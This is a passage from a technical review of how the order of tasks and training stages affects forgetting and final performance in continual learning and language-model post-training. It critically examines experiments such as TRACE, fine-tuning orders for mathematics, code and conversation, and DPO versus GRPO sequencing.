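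| Flatter minimum (curvature 2 instead of 10) | ½ (2 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.16) | 0.098 |
| Update of length 0.5 in the flat direction only | ½ (0.1 × 0.25) | 0.0125 |
| Update of length 0.5 in the sharp direction only | ½ (10 × 0.25) | 1.25 |

Doubling the length of an update quadruples the forgetting it causes. The direction matters even more, since two updates of the same length differ by a factor of 100 in how much forgetting they cause.

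Task order also matters in the same example. Let the second task, B, have curvature 1 in both weights around its own minimum. If training always reaches the minimum of the current task, the weights move the same distance in either order. With A first, the loss on A rises by 0.458. With B first, the loss on B rises by ½ (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.125. The task with the flatter minimum should therefore come first. A real network has many minima for each task, though, and the starting point determines which one training finds, so the distance may differ between the two orders.

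Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the upper bound can be loose in a large network. If an update spreads evenly over 1,000 directions and only one of them is curved, the loss rises by a thousandth of the bound, so the whole range of curvatures can matter more than the largest one. The formula also assumes that training on the first task reached a minimum. If that training stops early, the slope term remains and can be negative, in which case a small step on the second task also improves the first.

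To test the account, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on two tasks of Permuted MNIST, a benchmark in which every task is to recognize the same handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. One group of settings, which led to flat minima, combined dropout (randomly switching off units during training), a learning rate that starts high and decays, and small batches of data. The other group did not encourage flat minima. The figures are the two groups' forgetting scores for the first task.

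| | Flat settings for the second task | Ordinary settings for the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Flat settings for the first task | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary settings for the first task | 12.5 | 19.4 |

The settings for the first task made the larger difference, but those for the second also mattered. A high learning rate tends to lead to flatter minima for the current task, but it also moves the weights further from the previous task's solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a high rate and lowering it with every task. The Olmo 3 learning rates described earlier, which fall eightfold between supervised and preference training, happen to follow that advice.

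### An order chosen by curvature

Bell and Lawrence turned the formula into a distance between tasks. They trained a separate network on each task $j$ and computed its Hessian $H_j$. They then fed the trained network a batch from another task $k$ and recorded the gradient $g_k$, which is the direction of steepest increase in task $k$'s loss. Their distance from $j$ to $k$ is

$$c(j,k)=g_k^\top H_j\,g_k$$

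A single training step on task $k$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_k$, so the predicted rise in task $j$'s loss is $\tfrac12\eta^2c(j,k)$. The distance is not symmetric, because moving from task $j$ to task $k$ may cross a flat region while the reverse move crosses a steep one. A standard shortcut gives the product $H_jg_k$ directly, so computing the distance does not require the full Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a million weights.

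They used these distances to search all possible task orders for the ones with the smallest and largest sums of distances between consecutive tasks. They expected the order with the smallest sum to cause the least forgetting. They then trained new networks in both orders and in a random order. The tests covered gratings, pairs of MNIST digits, and pairs of photograph classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five tasks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

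| Network and data | Task sets | Forgetting avoided by the highest-curvature order, against the lowest | Against a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, gratings | 17 | 0.065* | 0.021 |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | 10 | 0.098* | 0.053* |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.105* | 0.043 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 18 | 0.035* | 0.026 |

The result was the reverse of what they expected. The highest-curvature order produced the least forgetting on every dataset, although it beat a random order significantly only on MNIST. An earlier test on 20 sets of gratings, in which they knew the true differences between tasks, gave a similar result. The longest path through the tasks produced 0.056 less forgetting than the shortest, but neither differed significantly from a random order.

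Bell and Lawrence suspect that a long path keeps tasks apart, so that the network's internal features for them overlap less. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which dissimilar tasks should be placed next to each other. Bell and Lawrence's distance probably measures dissimilarity more than damage, because it grows with the square of the gradient, which is large when a network does badly on the new task. The distance also describes only the first step of a run of 1,000 passes over the data, or 3,000 for ResNet-18, and the sum along the path counts only the damage that each task does to the one immediately before it. The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against the curvature formula, which concerns the whole change in weights.

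Gaining 0.02 to 0.05 over a random order requires training a separate model for every task before the real training starts. The benefit may also shrink with longer sequences. Bell and Lawrence note that it was smaller with ten CIFAR-100 tasks than with five CIFAR-10 tasks, but the two experiments differ in their images as well as in length. All their tasks had two classes, and all their networks started from random weights.

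### Scores for each task across orders

An average over tasks can hide large changes in individual ones. Yoon and colleagues were concerned about uses such as medical diagnosis, where the accuracy for one disease should not depend on when the developer added it. They train a model in $R$ different orders and write $P_t^r$ for the final score on task $t$ in order $r$. The order-normalized performance disparity of the task is

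$$\text{OPD}_t=\max_r P_t^r-\min_r P_t^r$$

They report the average disparity over all tasks and the largest for any task. In the invented example from the start of this report, task A finishes at 60 in one order and 79 in the other, and task B at 75 and 70. The disparities are 19 and 5, which average 12, while the average score differs by only 7 between the orders.

Disparity also reflects ordinary forgetting. If two equally difficult tasks each finish at 80 when trained last and at 60 when trained first, both orders average 70, so order has no effect on the final average. Yet each task has a disparity of 20. A high disparity therefore means that order affects which tasks score lower, not necessarily that some orders are better than others.

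Yoon and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and ran them in five random orders. All values in the table are in percentage points.

| Method | Final average accuracy | Average disparity | Largest disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 63.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Penalty on every weight change | 48.7 | 8.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on changing weights important to earlier tasks | 53.7 | 7.1 | 15.4 |
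| Progressive networks, which freeze old units and add new ones | 54.9 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Additive parameter decomposition (APD), their own method, with shared weights plus a small correction for each task | 60.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Task order cannot affect separate networks, so their disparity of 1.0 to 2.2 points is noise and gives a floor for judging the other rows. The gap between the highest and lowest score also tends to widen as more orders are tested, so figures from studies with different numbers of orders are hard to compare. *Hessian Aware Low-Rank Perturbation for Order-Robust Continual Learning* (2023) uses the same measure and reduces the noise by repeating each order with five random seeds.

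In another test, Yoon and colleagues trained on three quite different datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used that order and its reverse. Progressive networks averaged 74.7 percent with SVHN first and 83.7 percent with CIFAR-100 first. Piggyback, a method that learns which weights of a frozen network to switch off for each task, averaged 73.9 and 84.8 percent. Which method scored higher depended on the order, although the margins are about a point and come from three runs.

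Both methods freeze what they learned earlier, so neither can forget, and measuring forgetting alone would miss their order effect of 9 to 11 points. That effect comes entirely from how well later tasks can use the features from earlier ones. Under Piggyback, CIFAR-100 scored 67.2 percent as the first task and 41.2 percent as the last, after training only on house numbers had fixed the features.

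### Four orders of text datasets

In language benchmarks, researchers often choose a few task sequences, use the same ones for every method and average the results. In *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (2019), de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues also published the scores for each sequence. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on five text classification datasets in four randomly chosen orders. The datasets cover news articles (AGNews), product reviews (Yelp and Amazon), questions and answers (Yahoo) and encyclopedia entries (DBPedia). The column headings below name the last dataset in each order.

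| Method | Yahoo last | Yelp last | AGNews last | DBPedia last | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14.8 | 27.8 | 26.7 | 4.5 | 23.3 |
| Replay | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 44.6 | 22.6 |
| A-GEM | 70.6 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| MbPA | 68.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 0.2 |
| MbPA++ | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 0.7 |
| Joint training | 73.7 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 0.5 |

A-GEM uses stored examples to restrict the updates on new data. For each test question, MbPA retrieves 32 similar stored examples, briefly fine-tunes the model on them, answers, and then discards the changes. MbPA++ adds replay. Joint training has no task order, so for that row the researchers reshuffled the mixed data four times. The range of 0.5 across those shuffles again reflects only chance. MbPA's range is smaller, and MbPA++'s is only slightly larger. Both methods had access to every earlier example when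 answering, which largely explains why task order hardly mattered.

MbPA++ scored highest of the sequential methods in all four classification orders and all four question-answering orders, but the ranking below it changed with the order. In classification, A-GEM beat MbPA only when Yahoo came last. In question answering, plain fine-tuning beat A-GEM in two orders (57.7 against 56.1 and 58.2 against 57.9) and lost in the other two (55.1 against 58.4 and 41.6 against 52.4). A researcher who tested only one order could have concluded either that A-GEM clearly improves on plain fine-tuning or that it is worse.

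Forgetting is not the main cause of the collapse to 4.5. That order ends with DBPedia, and plain fine-tuning reached only 8.1 percent on DBPedia immediately after training on it. A model trained on DBPedia alone reached 30.5 percent, against 95.9 percent in joint training. Something went wrong in learning DBPedia without the other datasets, and putting it last exposed the problem. The plain fine-tuning row is also inconsistent, because the published scores for individual datasets average 22.0 with Yelp last and 21.3 with AGNews last, not 27.8 and 26.7. The range is large with either set of averages.

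### Swapping two tasks changes several things

Researchers often explain an order effect by pointing to a task's position or to the difficulty of its neighbours. Cai and Rostami (2024), in *Dynamic Transformer Architecture for Continual Learning of Multimodal Tasks*, did so for five tasks that combine images and text, in four sequences. Two of the sequences differ only in a swap:

- COCOQA, NLVR2, OKVQA, SNLI-VE, GQA
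- COCOQA, NLVR2, SNLI-VE, OKVQA, GQA

With Cai and Rostami's method, TAM-CL, the model forgot 22.6 percent of OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, when it was the third task and 27.3 percent when it was the fourth. These figures are the loss of accuracy as a share of what the model had gained over random guessing. Cai and Rostami would have expected more forgetting when the task came earlier, so they conclude that order matters and suggest task difficulty as the reason. They score difficulty by the number of training examples per possible answer, which makes SNLI-VE easy and GQA hard. OKVQA was followed immediately by SNLI-VE when it came third and by GQA when it came fourth.

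But the swap changed OKVQA's position, the tasks immediately before and after it, and the number of tasks still to come. The model also learned GQA less well when SNLI-VE came just before it (50.9 percent) than when OKVQA did (56.2 percent). A model that learns the last task less thoroughly may change its weights less and so forget less. Any of these differences could explain a gap of under five points, and so could chance, since Cai and Rostami report no repeated runs with different seeds.

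The other methods in the same experiment mostly point the opposite way.

| Method | Forgetting of OKVQA as third task | As fourth task |
|---|---|---|
| TAM-CL | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Dytox | 25.3% | 34.4% |
| EWC | 49.4% | 42.3% |
| Replay | 50.1% | 41.3% |
| FDR | 55.4% | 50.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.4% | 40.9% |

Only Dytox, a method for image tasks, shows the same pattern as TAM-CL. For the other four methods, the earlier position was worse, as expected from a simple account of forgetting. Plain fine-tuning ranks last of the six in the first sequence and third in the second. The difficulty score also fails for NLVR2, the easiest task by that measure. When NLVR2 came last in a third sequence, TAM-CL's forgetting of GQA, COCOQA and OKVQA at least doubled. Cai and Rostami suggest that the cause is NLVR2's unusual format, which has two images per question.

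A balanced set of sequences would better separate the effect of a task's position from the effects of its neighbours. With five tasks, ten sequences can place every task in each position twice and directly after every other task twice. But this design balances only the immediately preceding task, and it takes ten times as much training as a single sequence, even before repeating runs with new seeds.

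### Large language models

The standard sequence for large language models is *TRACE* (Wang et al., 2023). It has eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each: Chinese opinion classification, classification of central-bank statements (FOMC), meeting summaries, Python completion, school science questions (ScienceQA), two arithmetic tasks, and simplification of German news. The main tables report results for five models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained in that order. Wang and colleagues test each model on every earlier task after each stage, and the scores suggest that another order could have led to a very different conclusion.

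The smaller LLaMA-2 chat model scored 66 percent on FOMC after four tasks, 0 percent after the fifth, ScienceQA, and 60 percent after the sixth, the first arithmetic task. The larger version went from 75 to 3 to 72 percent. The low scores are worse than guessing, and a model cannot relearn central-bank language from arithmetic problems, so the knowledge was probably never lost. The drop probably came from the answer format. ScienceQA's training answers include an explanation, while the arithmetic answers are bare numbers. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), the official scoring for FOMC requires the output to match the reference exactly, so a correct answer followed by an explanation would count as wrong. If ScienceQA had come last, the benchmark would have recorded almost complete forgetting of FOMC.

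Training on ScienceQA also improved the models' performance on a separate test of general reasoning, while training on the other tasks lowered it. ScienceQA's place in the sequence could therefore affect the models' final general abilities as well.

Few later researchers have tested more than one task order. *SAE-FD* (2026) still describes TRACE as eight tasks in a fixed order, and Luo and colleagues (2026) ran each of their five reinforcement-learning sequences in only one order. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) is an exception, with two orders of TRACE. The second starts with the two arithmetic tasks and ends with ScienceQA, and all eight tasks change position. Testing two of the 40,320 possible orders is a rough check on whether a method's advantage survives reordering, but it can't show which change in the sequence mattered. The two arithmetic tasks are also next to each other in both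 orders. Every task's answers in this experiment include written reasoning, which may prevent the kind of format clash that affected FOMC.

The same caution applies to rankings of methods based on one task sequence. With 500 training examples per task, Wang and colleagues found average scores of 23.0 for plain fine-tuning, 41.3 for O-LoRA, 46.2 for progressive prompts, and 52.3 for joint training. O-LoRA keeps the updates for different tasks in separate directions, and progressive prompts learn a short input prefix for each task. The gap between plain fine-tuning and the other methods is wide enough that it would probably persist in another order. The gap of about five points between O-LoRA and progressive prompts is smaller than the range of A-GEM's scores across the four orders of text datasets.

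### Model size and pretraining

In theory, large pretrained models should be less sensitive to task order. Bell and Lawrence cite work that found flatter minima and less forgetting in pretrained networks, and later updates do less damage at a flatter minimum. Pretraining also supplies broad features from the start, so the first task no longer determines which features later tasks can use, as SVHN did for Piggyback. But less forgetting does not guarantee a smaller order effect, and there is little direct evidence on the question.

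Yoon and colleagues compared network sizes on 100 tasks of recognizing handwritten characters. With EWC, making the network about 16 times larger raised the average disparity slightly, from 14.9 to 15.2 points, and the maximum from 32.9 to 40.4. With the penalty on every weight change, the average fell from 13.4 to 11.4, but the maximum rose from 24.4 to 27.2. Greater size alone did not make these networks robust to order, but they were small by current standards and started from random weights.

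Although BERT was pretrained, its scores under plain fine-tuning spanned 23 points across four task orders. In TRACE, the 13-billion-parameter models forgot a little less of the eight tasks than the 7-billion-parameter ones, with average losses of 7.0 against 8.3 points for LLaMA-2 and 5.9 against 8.4 for Vicuna. But they lost far more on general tests, 13.3 points against 2.6 for LLaMA-2 and 9.3 against 2.8 for Vicuna, mostly in mathematics and reasoning, where the larger models started with higher scores. Since the tasks came in the same order each time, these figures measure forgetting, not sensitivity to order. A direct test of whether model size affects sensitivity to order would run the same set of orders, with several seeds each, on pretrained language models of at least two sizes.

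## Ordering instructions, specialised skills and new knowledge in supervised fine-tuning

A developer with several fine-tuning datasets, such as worked mathematics, code and ordinary conversation, can mix them or train on them one at a time. When every stage is supervised, the developer can use the same method and learning rate in both orders, which makes it easier to compare the two orders fairly. Even so, many researchers compare one sequence with a mixture and never test the reverse order.

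### Mathematics, code and conversation in six orders

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, fine-tuned Meta's pretrained LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights. They used 110,142 worked answers to about 7,500 school mathematics problems, 20,022 code examples, and 86,060 conversation examples that users had shared from ChatGPT and other chatbots. They made three passes over each dataset at the same peak learning rate. They tested mathematics on GSM8K, code on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and conversation on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of 10.

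They ran all six orders on the smallest model. The first row gives the score of a model trained only on the matching dataset.

| Order | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Conversation (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill trained alone | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 |
| Code, mathematics, conversation | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 |
| Mathematics, code, conversation | 29.7 | 15.9 | 5.65 |
| Code, conversation, mathematics | 48.2 | 9.8 | 4.70 |
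| Conversation, code, mathematics | 48.2 | 7.9 | 4.59 |
| Conversation, mathematics, code | 37.6 | 15.9 | 3.79 |
| Mathematics, conversation, code | 26.5 | 16.5 | 3.68 |

The last dataset largely decides the result. Whichever skill came last scored almost as well as it did alone, so there was little rigidity. Mathematics lost 11 to 23 points when it came earlier. Swapping the first two stages usually mattered much less. It changed the mathematics score by 1.7 points with conversation last and not at all with mathematics last. The exception was with code last, where mathematics scored 37.6 when it came second and 26.5 when it came first. In the latter case the model trained on both conversation and code after mathematics, and conversation seems to damage mathematics more than code does.

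Dong and colleagues point out that the code score fell most when code and conversation were the first two stages, and suggest that forgetting was worse because the two datasets are similar. Their own results are evidence against this. The code score was still 15.9 when the model trained on mathematics first, then code, then conversation. It dropped only when mathematics came last, and a model trained on mathematics alone scores 6.7 on code.

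Whole orders can be compared roughly by expressing each score as a share of the stand-alone score and averaging the three shares. By this measure, the best order (code, mathematics, conversation) kept 82 percent and the worst (mathematics, conversation, code) kept 69 percent. Dong and colleagues had picked the best order for their main experiments because they considered conversation the most important ability. Their comparison with joint training, which kept 91 percent, was therefore not biased against sequential training.

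This is a true reversal design. The large differences are convincing, but the small ones aren't, because each order was tested only once and a score of 16 percent on 164 problems has a standard error of about 3 points.

### A little specialised data in the last stage

Dong and colleagues compared four ways of using the same data for all three model sizes. Each cell lists the mathematics, code and conversation scores, in that order.

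| Strategy | 7 billion | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill trained alone | 49.1 / 18.4 / 5.88 | 51.4 / 17.1 / 6.13 | 57.9 / 26.8 / 6.63 |
| Joint training | 47.5 / 14.6 / 5.76 | 50.9 / 19.5 / 5.73 | 56.7 / 18.9 / 6.07 |
| Code, then mathematics, then conversation | 31.4 / 15.9 / 5.72 | 39.1 / 20.1 / 5.93 | 47.3 / 24.8 / 6.73 |
| Code and mathematics mixed, then conversation | 32.6 / 15.2 / 6.02 | 40.5 / 18.3 / 5.93 | 44.2 / 24.4 / 6.43 |
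| The same, with 1/256 of the code and mathematics data added to the last stage | 41.9 / 17.7 / 6.08 | 46.5 / 19.5 / 6.03 | 56.4 / 25.0 / 6.73 |

Joint training protected mathematics but weakened other skills. The largest model scored 18.9 on code after joint training and 24.8 after the three-stage sequence, and both larger models got their lowest conversation scores from joint training. The effect on mathematics also depended on the amount of data. With only 1/256 of each dataset, the largest model scored 36.5 on mathematics after training on all three and 29.2 after training on the mathematics examples alone. With the full datasets, mixing lowered the mathematics score slightly.

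Dong and colleagues call the strategy in the last row dual-stage mixed fine-tuning. Its last stage adds 430 mathematics examples and 78 code examples, together 0.6 percent of the stage, to 86,060 conversation examples. The two bottom rows differ only in those 508 examples, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the table. Adding them raised the mathematics scores of the three models by 9, 6 and 12 points. The smallest model's gain in code, from 15.2 to 17.7, is four problems and could be chance.

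Those 430 examples were too few to teach the skill again. The smallest model scored 12.7 on mathematics after training on them alone, barely above the 11.1 it scored after training only on conversation. Most of the mathematical ability must therefore have survived the conversation stage in some form, and the extra examples kept it usable. The score on TRACE's central-bank task fell to zero and recovered one stage later, which suggests something similar.

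Adding more old data in the last stage improves mathematics but weakens conversation. With a quarter of the specialised data, the smallest model scored 48.4 on mathematics, but its conversation score fell from 6.08 to 5.69. Three random draws of the 1/256 sample gave mathematics scores between 41.3 and 42.0, so the choice of examples hardly mattered. Dong and colleagues did not repeat the other strategies in this way. They published two code scores, 19.5 and 17.1, for joint training of the 13-billion-parameter model.

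They also ran the two-stage recipe in only one direction. The reverse would train on conversation first, then on mathematics and code with a little conversation data mixed in. It might have preserved conversation with just as little added data and left mathematics at nearly its full score. They did not reorder the tasks for the larger models either. In the one three-stage sequence they ran at every size, mathematics fell 18 points below its stand-alone score in the smallest model, 12 in the middle one and 11 in the largest. As with TRACE, this shows that larger models forget less, but not that they are less sensitive to order.

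### Questions before documents

The mathematics, code and conversation datasets all teach a model to do something. A developer may also want to teach it new facts, and the usual recipe has two steps. First the model continues pretraining on documents that contain the facts, and then it trains on question-answer pairs so that it can retrieve them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested whether the questions should come first. The losses for a document $d$ and for a question $q$ with answer $a$ are

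$$L_d=-\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_t\log P(d_t\mid d_{<t}),\qquad L_a=-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t\log P(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})$$

Both are next-token prediction. The first counts every token of the text and the second only the tokens of the answer.

Jiang and colleagues collected the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023, which Llama 2 was unlikely to have seen, and had a language model write roughly five questions for each. The model being trained had to learn facts from 256 articles about films and was tested on the questions about them. Another 1,720 film articles and their questions served as practice material. Scores are the percentage of test questions that the model answered exactly right without seeing the article.

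| Training sequence | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New documents only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All documents, then practice questions (the usual recipe) | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Practice questions, then documents | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Everything mixed in one stage | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions mixed with their documents, then new documents | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Practice questions, then the same mixture, then new documents | 48.1 | – |

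Given the article to read, the smaller model answered 72.2 percent, so even the best recipe recovers much less than the documents contain.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "pre-instruction-tuning" for training on questions before documents. Their main result is that the smaller model's score rose from 30.3 to 48.1 percent. A looser score, which checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, rose from 34.7 to 54.4. Only about 2 of the 17.8 points gained on the main score come from putting the questions before the documents. Mixing the practice questions with their own documents adds 13 more, and a preliminary stage of questions alone adds the rest. In the 70-billion-parameter model, moving the questions forward gave 8 of the 16 points gained. But that model got three passes over the practice questions when they came first and one when they came last, so the two runs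 differ in more than order.

Four comparisons on the smaller model come closer to a pure swap.

| What changed places | Questions first | Documents first |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions and new documents, with no practice documents | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| Practice questions and their documents, grouped by film | 38.2 | 27.2 |
| Practice questions and their documents, interleaved | 45.9 | 43.2 |
| A question-only stage, before or after the mixed stage | 48.1 | 44.4 |

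In the grouped arrangement, three copies of a film's questions come directly before or after three copies of its article. In the interleaved arrangement, the model passes through all the films three times, with each film's questions just before or just after its article. Swapping the order in the grouped arrangement gives the strongest evidence for an order effect. When the documents came first, the practice stage gave no improvement over training on the new documents alone (27.2 against 27.6). The gap is probably smaller in the interleaved arrangement because the swap only partly reverses the order. From the second pass on, the model has already trained on a film's questions when it sees the article again, whichever came first.

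With roughly 1,260 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 11-point gap is far larger than that, but the gaps of 1.5 and 2.7 points are not. Still, putting questions first gave the higher score in all four comparisons.

Question-answer pairs are simple, while a document packs many facts into one passage and often leaves their subject implicit. The article on the film *Oppenheimer*, for example, names the editor in a sentence that doesn't mention the film. Jiang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model that has already learned how people ask for such facts will store them in a form it can retrieve when asked, which would be a case of transfer.

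Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations. To see whether the usual recipe failed because the question stage made the model forget the new documents, they mixed those documents back into that stage, but the score stayed at 30.2. To see whether practice on any documents was enough, they trained on the practice documents alone before the new ones, which gave 26.9. Doubling the weight of the words that appear in answers did not help either. They also mixed 64 question-answer pairs into the documents-only run, because they found that the model otherwise lost the answer format. This guards against the kind of scoring artefact that probably affected TRACE.

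These controls make forgetting an unlikely cause, but they don't show directly that the model stores facts differently. The benefit carried over to other subjects. A model that practised on articles from other domains answered 36.9 percent of the film questions, compared with 23.6 percent for the usual recipe. Learning the facts also eroded older knowledge. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a 2019 set of questions mostly about Wikipedia articles, fell as training on the documents became more thorough.

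### Documents and instructions in domain adaptation

Companies that adapt a model to a field such as finance usually start with one already trained as an assistant. They train it on text from the field, then on instructions, and then sometimes on preference pairs. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*, developed a recipe using the 8-billion-weight instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. They found that training on financial text taught the model financial concepts but caused considerable forgetting of general concepts and of instruction following. Instruction training caused little forgetting, but alone it did not prepare the model well for new kinds of task.

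They therefore merged the two stages. The two losses differ only in whether they include the prompt, so mixing the data is enough. They had collected about 8 billion tokens of documents and 3 million instruction prompts, and cut the documents down to the size of the instruction data. This cut makes it harder to isolate the benefit of mixing, since a shorter document stage would probably have caused less forgetting even without the instructions.

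Preference training on about 32,000 prompts followed as a separate stage. The table shows how some scores changed along the way.

| Test | Starting model | After the joint stage | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions from the chartered financial analyst exam (%) | 34.4 | 35.6 | 55.6 |
| Financial knowledge (%) | 65.7 | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, MT-Bench (of 10) | 7.88 | 7.29 | 7.36 |
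| Travel insurance claims (%) | 6.4 | 98.5 | 41.5 |
| Financial distress, Taiwanese data (%) | 12.0 | 96.4 | 40.8 |

The joint stage did not remove forgetting altogether, since the conversation score fell by 0.6. The exam score improved only with preference training.

In *Domain-adaptive Post-training For Financial LLMs*, Ke and colleagues also varied the data at each stage, using financial data, general data or a mixture. They concluded that forgetting is worst in the document stage and mildest in preference training, where adding general data made no real difference. But that result concerns general concepts and tasks. The insurance and distress scores fell by more than 50 points during the preference stage, much more than any score on the general tests. Ke and colleagues suggest that these tasks are so easy that explicit reasoning hurts performance.

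Joint training is compared here only with the usual sequence, so the results don't show whether documents or instructions should come first. Jiang and colleagues' result doesn't directly support starting from an assistant model, even though such a model has already had its instruction training when it meets the new documents. They measured recall of new facts, while this study measured retention of old abilities. Both groups agree that training on documents can overwrite question answering. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the practice questions dropped from almost perfect to 30 percent after the model trained on the matching documents, and they also remedied this by mixing the questions and documents.

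More recent work on specialised domains mostly changes when general data or domain data enters training, and stops short of swapping the order.

- *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow financial dataset can improve some financial tasks while weakening others that the starting model already handled. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, reduced the loss. So did merging, which averages the weights of the tuned and starting models.
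- *Balancing Knowledge Breadth and Task Depth for Effective Domain Adaptation Fine-Tuning* proposes an order that runs from general to specialised material and, within each group, from easier to harder kinds of task. The method beat the second-best alternative by 2.49 percent on medical tests and 1.2 percent on financial ones. Those margins belong to the whole method, including its grouping of the data, so they don't measure the value of that direction over its reverse.
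- *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) moves part of the domain data back into pretraining, as a small fraction of the general web text, and then fine-tunes on the domain as usual. On domains far from web text, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way did better than one with 3 billion that met the domain data only in fine-tuning. Mixed with general text, the domain data could repeat many more times before the model overfitted. The extra training cost pays for itself after roughly a trillion tokens of use, because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

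In the last case, the early-exposure model trains on domain data in two stages and the comparison model in one. The result supports starting early, but the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of the additional training.

### Swaps that changed little

*Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) tests both stage orders on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, with two question-answering datasets in one stage and two summarisation datasets in the other. With question answering first, the model scored 70.5 on question answering and 40.9 on summarisation. With summarisation first, it scored 70.4 and 40.8, and alternating between the stages one pass at a time gave 70.3 and 40.7. The paper concludes that stage order has negligible impact and attributes this to its design. Each stage trains only its own adapter blocks, which are small sets of added weights, so later stages cannot overwrite what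 earlier ones learned. Dong and colleagues' stages did not have this protection, so the two results are compatible.

*CLASS-IT* (2025) tested BabyLMs, much smaller models whose training text is limited to roughly what a child might encounter. Training on the instruction datasets one after another was consistently better than training on a mixture, the opposite of Dong and colleagues' result for mathematics. The order of the datasets seemed to matter less, though transcribed telephone conversations followed by question answering looked better than the reverse. *CLASS-IT* notes as a caveat that the datasets differ in size. A model trained only on question answering did better than one that was then trained on conversations, so the conversation data may simply have been a poor last stage.

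## Changing the order of supervised, preference and reinforcement training

Stages that use different methods are harder to swap fairly than two supervised stages, because their learning rates and training text usually differ. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reduces this problem by using the same questions and learning rate for DPO and reinforcement learning, and it runs them in both orders.

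### Five paths through the same opinions

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults and kept those on which two groups gave different majority answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). The researchers used half of each set for training, with every question reworded in 25 ways. They then tested the models on the original questions, including the half not used in training.

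Each pair of groups had eleven versions of the training data, in which the first group's answers made up 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. For a 70 percent mixture on the party questions, the methods used the data as follows:

- **SFT** had the Democratic answer as its example in 70 percent of cases and the Republican answer in the rest.
- **DPO** always compared the two groups' answers, and preferred the Democratic one in 70 percent of pairs.
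- **GRPO**, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reinforces answers scoring above the average for their prompt, sampled eight answers at a time. A draw with a 70 percent chance of "Democratic" decided which group's answer earned the reward for all eight.

Three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. SFT always came first because, before fine-tuning, the models chose the first option on about 95 percent or more of the questions. They had to learn to answer with an option number before the other methods could work. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when SFT comes later.

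The agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first group, among those that match either group. Suppose a model trained on the 70 percent mixture gives the Democratic answer to 84 questions out of 100, the Republican answer to 14, and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score is 84 / 98 = 0.857. The amplification score is the agreement score minus the first group's share of the training mixture, here 0.857 − 0.70 = 0.157, or 15.7 points. For mixtures below one half, the sign is flipped so that a positive score always means the model is more lopsided than its data.

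### Preference training before or after reinforcement learning

The table shows amplification, in points, on the questions that the training data covered. Each figure is an average over the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that are neither balanced nor one-sided. The highest possible average is 25. A model that still agreed equally with both groups after its last stage, whatever the data, would average −25.

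| Path | Llama | Qwen3 | OLMo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

The models came closest to reproducing the mixture they trained on when DPO came before GRPO, and amplified it about three times as much when GRPO came first. The difference went in the same direction in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair, all except Qwen3 on education.

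The results for individual models are less uniform than the averages. DPO then GRPO had the lowest score of the five paths in six of the nine combinations, but never on Qwen3. When the party experiment was repeated with three random seeds, the order gap was 17 points for Llama and 11.5 for Qwen3, far more than the seeds could produce. The gap for OLMo was only 4 points and could be chance, since the standard deviation between seeds at a single mixture was about 9 points for the GRPO-then-DPO path.

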